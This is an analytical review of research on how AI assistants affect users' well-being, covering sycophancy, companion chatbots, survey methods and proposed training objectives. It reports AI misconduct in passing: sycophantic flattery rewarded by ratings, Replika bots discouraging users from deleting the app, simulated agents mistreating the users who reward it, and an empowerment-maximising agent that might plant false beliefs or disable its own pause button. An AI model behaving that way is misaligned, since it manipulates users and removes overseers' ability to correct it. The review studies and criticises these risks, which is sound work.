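OpenAI then said that it would add tests of sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The case is good evidence about the incentive but not about the harm, because OpenAI published no estimate of how many of those people had acted on bad advice.

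### Emotional conversations in company records

Few conversations with general assistants are mainly emotional. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, counted 131,484 such conversations among about 4.5 million, or 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

These averages hide large differences between users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence, as they did in the accompanying trial by MIT and OpenAI.

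Suppose 1% of users show strong emotion in half of their conversations and everyone else does so in one conversation in a thousand. If all users have equally many conversations, only 0.6% of conversations will be emotional, but 83% of those will come from that 1% of users. A developer who reads a random sample of conversations could easily conclude there is little to worry about.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for the risk that Claude would shape a user's beliefs, values or actions so heavily that it compromised their judgement. The Decoder gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude could distort the user's beliefs by agreeing, or their actions by drafting an angry message that they send unchanged. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 conversation in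 1,300, for distorted values in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

At those rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. This figure covers only potential distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next or whether the partner really was manipulative.

Anthropic found that users tended to view these conversations favourably, which is the more worrying result for anyone who trains on ratings. According to The Decoder, even users who had acted on false beliefs rated the conversations positively. Someone who does not know that a belief is false has no reason to give the conversation a thumbs down for it.

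### Companion chatbots and lower well-being

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, lovers and therapists. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their conversations. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

When participants were asked for their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. But 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who shared their conversations had at least one that the researchers classed as companionship. A company that asked only for users' main reason would miss most of this use.

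People who chose companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower in well-being than the others. The gap was larger among those who used chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. But more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

Lonely people may be more likely to use companion chatbots. This self-selection, in which people's own characteristics influence whether they use a product, can make a helpful product look harmful. Suppose half of a population is lonely, with an average well-being of 4 out of 10, and the other half averages 7. Suppose also that a companion chatbot raises any user's well-being by 0.5. If 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use it, users will average 5.1 and non-users 5.8. Users will look 0.7 points worse off, even though the chatbot made every one of them better off.

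Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Their measure of well-being makes it harder to tell whether this use affects well-being, because three of its six items concern loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who turns to a chatbot for lack of friends will score badly on those items before the first conversation. Adjusting for the number of friends helps only partly, since a person can have many friends and still be lonely.

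Researchers call it reverse causation when well-being affects how much people use a system, rather than use affecting well-being. Both can happen at once. A 2026 article from Stanford University describes a possible vicious circle in which isolated people turn to companion chatbots, see other people less and become lonelier.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence, because researchers can see which change came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Loneliness appeared to lead people to use chatbots for companionship, and this use appeared to make them lonelier later. That fits the vicious circle, though something else could still cause both. For example, a person who moves to a new city might start using a chatbot in the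 first month and miss old friends most in the sixth.

### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

*Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Respondents rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and Anthropic could compare their answers with records of what they did.

In the ordinary chat product, time spent, days active, number of conversations and length of time as a user were almost unrelated to any of the four ratings. Heavier use of Claude Code, a tool for programmers, was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction, perhaps because higher incomes make both more likely.

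How deliberately people used AI mattered more. Anthropic asked whether they had thought about their use and could control it, or reached for AI out of habit. While 86% called their use a considered choice, 38% said that they sometimes used AI out of habit, so at least 24% must have agreed with both. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary in Chinese, gives these results:

| Rating | Correlation with deliberate use | Share of variation | Change by September |
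|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% | Not significant |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% | Not significant |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% | From 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% | Not significant |

When the researchers adjusted for some people's habit of rating everything highly, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. Age may also play a part. People aged 18 to 24 averaged 3.54 out of 5 for deliberate use, and those aged 65 or over averaged 4.50.

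Claude could still have an effect despite the lack of a correlation with time spent. If an extra hour helps half of users and harms the other half equally, the correlation will be zero. Claude might also make no difference per hour and still replace some contact with people, which would fit the results of Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial.

Only the capability rating changed significantly. The fall was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24, at 0.27 points. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much they used Claude explained it. Another possible explanation is that many young people start a course or a job in September. The survey had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, so it cannot separate the effect of using Claude from the effect of these life changes.

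It is also unclear what people were counting when they rated their overall capability. In interviews with 535 users, 80% said they had gained or improved a skill and 15% said one had got worse. Yet people who reported a declining skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. About 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of those of improved skills. Testing what people can do without AI would measure their own ability more directly than another questionnaire.

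Only 28% of the original group answered in September. The fall from 4.21 to 4.12 compares the same 624 people, so it was not caused by more confident people dropping out, but it may not apply to the 1,568 who did not return. If their average capability rose by 0.04 points, the average for the whole group would not have fallen. People who stopped using Claude because it was bad for them may be especially likely to be missing.

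Anthropic was studying its own product and wrote its own questions, although validated questionnaires existed. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher, criticised this choice and doubted that the sample represented people in general. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted the conflict of interest but thought the results plausible. Anthropic did publish an unflattering result, the fall in capability, but it still decided what to measure.

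Outside researchers can rarely check such work, because a few companies hold most of the data. In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which outsiders could have their own questions answered from records of Claude conversations. Anthropic paid for the analyses and still controlled access to the results, reviewing each one before sharing it, partly to protect users' privacy.

### If "deliberate use" became a target

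In the survey, people with low scores for deliberate use tended to rate their relationships and self-knowledge lower, so they may be worth asking about their experience. But this does not establish that users' lives would improve if Anthropic raised their scores. Anthropic itself suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, in which case self-knowledge leads to deliberate use.

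Even if the correlation were entirely causal, raising deliberate use by one standard deviation would raise life satisfaction by only 0.17 standard deviations.

The average score could also rise without any user's score changing. Suppose 60 deliberate users score 4.2 and 40 habitual ones score 3.2, for an average of 3.8. If half of the habitual users leave, the average rises to 3.95. Some of those who left may be better off, but the average would be the same if they had switched to a worse chatbot.

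An assistant could raise individual scores by asking people at the start of every conversation whether they had chosen to be there. Some would close the app, which might do them good, but others would learn to say yes. The woman who asks for reassurance about her partner every evening opens the app with a clear purpose, so she could truthfully call her use a considered choice, and the agent would earn a high reward for reassuring her again.

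In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. Between March and September, users' overall scores for deliberate use did not change significantly, while their agreement that they could control their use fell. Neither result shows whether the feature worked, because the survey was not a randomised trial. To find out whether encouraging deliberate use helps, Anthropic could offer the encouragement to randomly chosen users, then follow up everyone, including those who leave.

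### What developers say they optimise and monitor

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about how much time people spent using ChatGPT than about whether they left having done what they came for. It also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Returning is a sensible sign of usefulness when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, but not when someone comes back every evening for reassurance.

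Two months later OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. These tests are based on a model's replies, so they can show whether the replies encourage people to depend on ChatGPT, but not whether a particular person has become dependent.

In spring 2026 Anthropic used examples of personal guidance to train two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. When people asked for relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the model before it, and sycophancy also fell on other topics. Anthropic acknowledges that what good guidance is and how to measure it are still open questions.

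In Anthropic's user survey, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained a clearly sycophantic reply in spring. Much of the gap reflected differences in what people talked about. Measured per user, it shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3 after the researchers adjusted for the type of conversation. By September the rates had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men, which Anthropic attributes partly to its own efforts.

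Over the same six months, the people who answered both surveys reported no significant improvement in life satisfaction, self-knowledge or relationships. The reduction in flattery may have had a benefit too small to detect, or other events may have offset it. The reduction was worth making for honesty alone, but developers cannot conclude from a lower rate of sycophancy that users' lives are going better.

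## Proposals for better objectives, and objections to them

Reducing flattery removes one way for an assistant to fail, but it does not give the assistant a better objective. Anderson and colleagues argue in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that developers should offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and the ordinary mode would remain for work such as coding and summarising.

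### Roles that the user chooses

In this mode, the user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. Suppose the woman who asks every evening about a man's messages wants to send him an angry reply. A concierge would write it, a collaborator might ask what she hopes he will answer, and a coach might point out that she has asked about his silence twelve evenings in a row. Whenever the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, based on the evidence or on goals she had stated, and she could overrule it or change its role.

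The software would also track patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It would first slow the conversation, name the pattern and ask whether the user wanted it to take a different role. Stronger suggestions, such as seeking help elsewhere, would come later.

### Three training signals

Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals for training such a mode. The easiest to collect is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to well-being: whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider another person's perspective, and supports her feelings without endorsing her interpretation. "He's probably just busy" would score badly. A reply that acknowledged how miserable waiting is, and then asked what she wanted to know from him, would score well. But the sixtieth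 such reply would score as well as the first, so an agent trained only on these markers could give her high-scoring replies every evening without ever reducing her need to ask. Researchers would also have to show that replies with these features lead to better outcomes.

A more resource-intensive signal comes from a second model, which reads the conversation so far and predicts the outcome. Suppose it predicts that the woman's clarity about the relationship will be 4.0 out of 10 in two months. A comforting reply lowers the prediction to 3.8 and a candid one raises it to 4.5, so the agent receives −0.2 or +0.5 tonight instead of waiting two months. This helps with credit assignment but, like potential-based shaping, cannot correct a badly chosen outcome. The prediction is also a new proxy. If people who end up with more clarity tend to write in short, decisive sentences, the agent could earn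 reward by getting her to write that way.

The most expensive signal to collect compares whole series of conversations by their outcomes and favours those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Nobody has to work out which reply made the difference, but a series may have ended well for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a devoted partner. If a better policy improves outcomes by 0.2 SD, reliably distinguishing that improvement from chance would take roughly 300 pairs of users, each followed for two months. Regret can also fade because the assistant has persuaded the user that the two months were well spent.

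### Four objections

Anderson and colleagues report no experiment with such a mode, but they answer four objections to it.

Ordinary preference training already produces assistants that most people find usable and agreeable, and a well-being mode might feel intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would keep the ordinary assistant as the default. That meets the objection but limits how much good the proposal can do. Since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the sycophantic chatbot, many people whom a candid assistant could help may never switch the well-being mode on.

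A second worry is that long-term well-being is too hard to measure, or that measuring it would require surveillance. The reply is that follow-up questions should be voluntary, few and designed to protect privacy, and that developers currently optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. The comparison is fair, and the reply is convincing about evaluation. It is much less convincing about training, because it does not show that the answers would be good enough to train on. Most participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial returned after two to three weeks, but most people in Anthropic's survey did not answer again six months later. An agent trained only on those who answered would learn nothing from people who had given up on it. The most useful question, whether the woman has talked to the man, also concerns someone who never agreed to take part.

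The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues reply that users can choose the AI's role, see its reasons for pushing back and overrule it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. But even when users choose a coach, the developer decides what counts as successful coaching. A developer who rewards clarity has decided that it matters more to the woman to know where she stands than to have a peaceful evening.

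*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. By this test, a well-being mode would have to let users choose the outcome as well as the role. Even then, months of coaching might change what the woman wants, and her later consent would be partly a result of the coaching.

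Finally, developers could change only the product around the model, which is faster than retraining it. Anderson and colleagues answer that a model trained for approval will keep working against such features. Armstrong's patient, for example, told her chatbot not to sugarcoat its replies but still went back to it for reassurance. However, students who used Flourish, whose chatbot steers people towards activities, reported more positive feelings than students on a waiting list. That trial tested a whole product, so it cannot show how much retraining would add. Anderson and colleagues' reply is the least secure of the four, and a trial that gave two differently trained models the same product features could settle the question.

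### Flourishing and relationships as targets

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to change the goal of the AI alignment field. They compare current safety work with twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned a great deal about mental illness but could not determine from that alone what a good life is. An assistant can likewise break no rules and still do little to help anyone. They propose "positive alignment", which means building systems that stay safe and also actively support flourishing, in ways that users and communities define for themselves.

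Their most concrete addition is a measure they call scaffolded success. An assistant succeeds if it helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone next time. For the woman, it would measure whether after two months she can read an ambiguous message and decide what to do without opening the app, which five-star ratings would not show.

Such outcomes take time, so Laukkonen and colleagues also want short-term measures that predict them, such as an immediate change in a person's sense of autonomy, competence or relatedness. An immediate gain in relatedness may be misleading, though. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood but less satisfied with their real social interactions.

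Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, start from the fact that a long relationship changes the person in it. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI system with people's goals while accounting for how the system and the user influence each other. Its opposite is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape what people want or perceive, to gain short-term reward while harming their long-term psychological well-being. For example, some Replika companion chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

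Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, each tied to a basic psychological need. Competence is at stake when an assistant must choose between giving help now and letting someone learn. Autonomy is at stake when the assistant has helped to form the preferences it serves. Relatedness is at stake when time with the assistant competes with time with other people. They explain why a fixed reward is inadequate and ask for studies of real relationships instead of simulated ones, but they do not turn the dilemmas into a reward.

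### Protecting people's options

If an agent can change what people want, perhaps it should aim to preserve their ability to pursue whatever they come to want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that carrying out people's stated intentions is not enough. An assistant that earns reward by satisfying people's wishes, and can also influence them, may earn it more easily by simplifying those wishes than by satisfying complicated ones. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from and the means to achieve them. People are also poor at noticing when they are losing agency, since they can feel in control when they are not.

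In the simulation that supports this, a person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random outside influences make the value she places on each option drift, but she keeps using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add a truthful assistant that knows her values, recommends the option it rates highest and slightly raises the value she places on that option. Although each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influences, she ends up choosing a single option almost every time.

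The result follows from how the simulation works, because the random influences largely cancel out and the nudges do not. The simulation still fairly illustrates how small pushes in one direction can add up. It is less clear whether the person has lost anything, since by her changed values she collects more reward than she did without the assistant, and on the simplest desire theory she is better off.

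Mitelut and colleagues propose adding a term for agency to the agent's objective. The term is the sum of the future values of a person's goals, with any value that has declined first multiplied by a penalty factor. They want to prevent a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of others, but the formula still allows this. Suppose four goals are worth 5 each, for a total of 20, and an action would leave one worth 21 and the others worth nothing. Zero multiplied by the penalty factor is still zero, so the total rises to 21 and the agent takes the action.

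The simulation used a simpler rule, a hard limit on how far the assistant could shift an option's value. Under that limit the person kept more of her options, a result the paper calls trivial.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, work out a full objective of this kind. Their agent never tries to learn what a person actually wants. For each goal *g* that she might have, it estimates V(g), the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, given the mistakes people make and what everyone else, including the agent, is likely to do. Her effective number of goals is

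X = V(g₁)^ζ + V(g₂)^ζ + …

and her power, in bits, is W = log₂ X. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has X = 4 and 2 bits of power. If she has only an even chance of reaching whichever one she picks, X is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she has 0 bits.

To combine several people, the agent computes

U = −(1/X₁^ξ + 1/X₂^ξ + …)^η,

with ξ = 1 and η = 1.1 in the experiments. It then adds up U over time, with a discount for later steps. Suppose two people have four goals each, so that each has 2 bits. U is −0.47. If one person had sixteen goals and the other had one, they would still have 4 bits between them, but U would fall to −1.07. With ξ = 1, no gain to someone who already has at least one bit can make up for taking another person's last choice between two options. For a fixed group, this ranks outcomes as the welfare functions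 in *GTAlign* do at ρ = −1, applied to numbers of goals instead of happiness.

The agent is more likely to take actions with higher scores, but it does not always take the highest-scoring one. If two actions score −1.0 and −1.2, it takes the better one about 71% of the time with the setting used in the experiments. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation, and they chose it partly to reduce the harm if their formula omits some important aspect of power.

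The mathematics implies some sensible behaviour. The agent would offer people a limited menu, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. In a simple case, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. This is about six when β and ζ are both 2. The agent would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

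Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from the human's goal. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, although it did not know the goal. The experiment had only one human, so it could not test how the objective shares power between people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the equations and derives much of their form from explicit conditions, such as requiring that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one count as an improvement. It leaves tests to a companion paper.

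*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* provides some evidence that helping one person can reduce another's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant in grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions determine what happens next, while a bystander moved around the same space. Compared with a reference assistant that was not trained to help the user, this assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. In an office, a scheduling assistant might similarly keep booking the last meeting room for a manager. Training the assistant on both people's empowerment raised the bystander's influence in 52% of 106 affected layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

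### Can human power be gamed?

An agent can raise a person's measured power without making her life better, most obviously by adding trivial options, because the formula treats all goals alike. If the woman can reach sixteen goals for certain, four new playlists raise X to 20, while the chance to have an honest talk with the man raises it only to 17. Somebody has to decide which goals go on the list and how finely to divide them, which requires much of the judgement about what matters that the proposal was meant to avoid.

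The preference for reliability causes a related problem. Suppose she has an 80% chance of a pleasant evening if she wants one, and a 20% chance of making the relationship work. An agent that changed these to 90% and 10% would raise X from 0.68 to 0.82 by making an easy goal easier and a hard one harder. Mitelut and colleagues fear this loss of risky but rewarding options.

Dependence on the agent need not lower the score either. V(g) includes the agent's help, so a woman who can manage her relationships only with that help counts as powerful for as long as she has it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent plan as if it might start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power, so that it has a reason to leave people able to cope without it.

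Heitzig and Potham also say their agent might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them coordinate, and might disable its own pause button if it judged itself very helpful. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the agent would cause them only when they increased total power. That reasoning assumes the agent's estimate is right. If its model of the world were inaccurate, both actions could look empowering when they were not, and people would need the pause button to correct the error. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach.

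### Hard limits and stopping early

Every objective so far is a proxy that an agent might optimise too hard, so it makes sense to limit the optimisation as well. Anderson and colleagues propose giving the agent separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency, with explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate a conflict.

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a bound. Suppose an honest, supportive reply earns 6 points and a false reassurance earns 9. With a penalty of 2 points for each falsehood, the false reassurance still scores higher, 7 to 6. If a bound instead limits false reassurance to at most 1% of replies, the agent may not exceed that rate, however many points false reassurance earns.

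A limit on the average rate of false reassurance can fail to protect a small group of users. Williams and colleagues' simulated agents learned to mistreat only the 2% of users who rewarded mistreatment. If the limit were an average of 1% of replies, such an agent could give false reassurance in half of its replies to that group and never to anyone else. A limit for each user would prevent this if the software could recognise false reassurance more reliably than Williams and colleagues' filter recognised manipulation.

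Developers can also stop training before further optimisation of the proxy makes the true goal worse. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule did this in small artificial worlds, but it gave up considerable reward. A developer of a real assistant might instead save a version at each stage of training, test each on a different group of users and keep the last one that improved their well-being. This would be slow and expensive. If a detectable difference is roughly one that is twice its standard error, a comparison of two randomised groups needs about 800 people per version to detect a difference of 0.1 SD, and about 20,000 to detect one of 0.02 SD. Each comparison also takes as long as the follow-up period. This method could therefore detect a large decline in well-being but would probably miss the start of a slow one.

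### Measures kept out of training

A developer can notice such a decline only with a measure that the agent has not learned to raise. The developer might train on markers in each reply and a monthly question about clarity, and keep other measures out of the reward, such as the WHO-5, how often the woman sees her friends and whether she has spoken to the man. If the trained measures rise and the others do not, the agent has probably learned little more than how to raise the trained ones.

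Suh and colleagues' experiment shows the value of a separate check, although it concerned help with writing. Only the second simulator correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. The better assistant had been trained with that simulator, so the simulator was an independent check only on the other one. OpenAI, by contrast, used the same kind of feedback to train its flattering update and to decide to release it.

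A measure outside the reward can still become a target if developers use it to choose which version to release. Suppose they test 20 versions that all have the same effect on well-being, and the standard error of each result is 0.05 SD. The highest-scoring version will score about 0.09 SD above average by luck alone, nearly as large as the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after a two-week break from AI. The developers would need to test that version again on new people, ideally with a measure they had not used to choose it.

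Measures that are used together need to have different weaknesses, since an assistant that made people answer more cheerfully would raise all their questionnaire scores at once. A friend's account or a record of what a person did would be a better check on that person's answers than another questionnaire, though both intrude more on privacy, including other people's.

### IEEE 7010

In May 2020 the engineers' professional association IEEE published a standard for such checks, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being (IEEE, 2020). Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe its five activities in *IEEE 7010*. A company works out whom its system might affect and asks those people about it. It then chooses indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, community and satisfaction with life,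 and collects data before and after people start using the system. It uses the results to improve the system, then repeats the process.

Unlike a user rating, this covers people who never use the product, such as the man whose messages the woman uploads. The standard also asks for comparison data on similar populations, which Anthropic's survey of Claude users lacked. Self-selection can still distort such a comparison, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that a change in well-being is difficult to trace to one system.

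IEEE 7010 does not supply a reward for training an agent or a rule for weighing one domain of well-being against another. It is voluntary, and when Schiff and colleagues wrote about it, no case studies of its use existed. The company also makes most of the decisions about how to respond to its findings. It could carry out all five activities, find that its users had become lonelier, and still decide how much to change.
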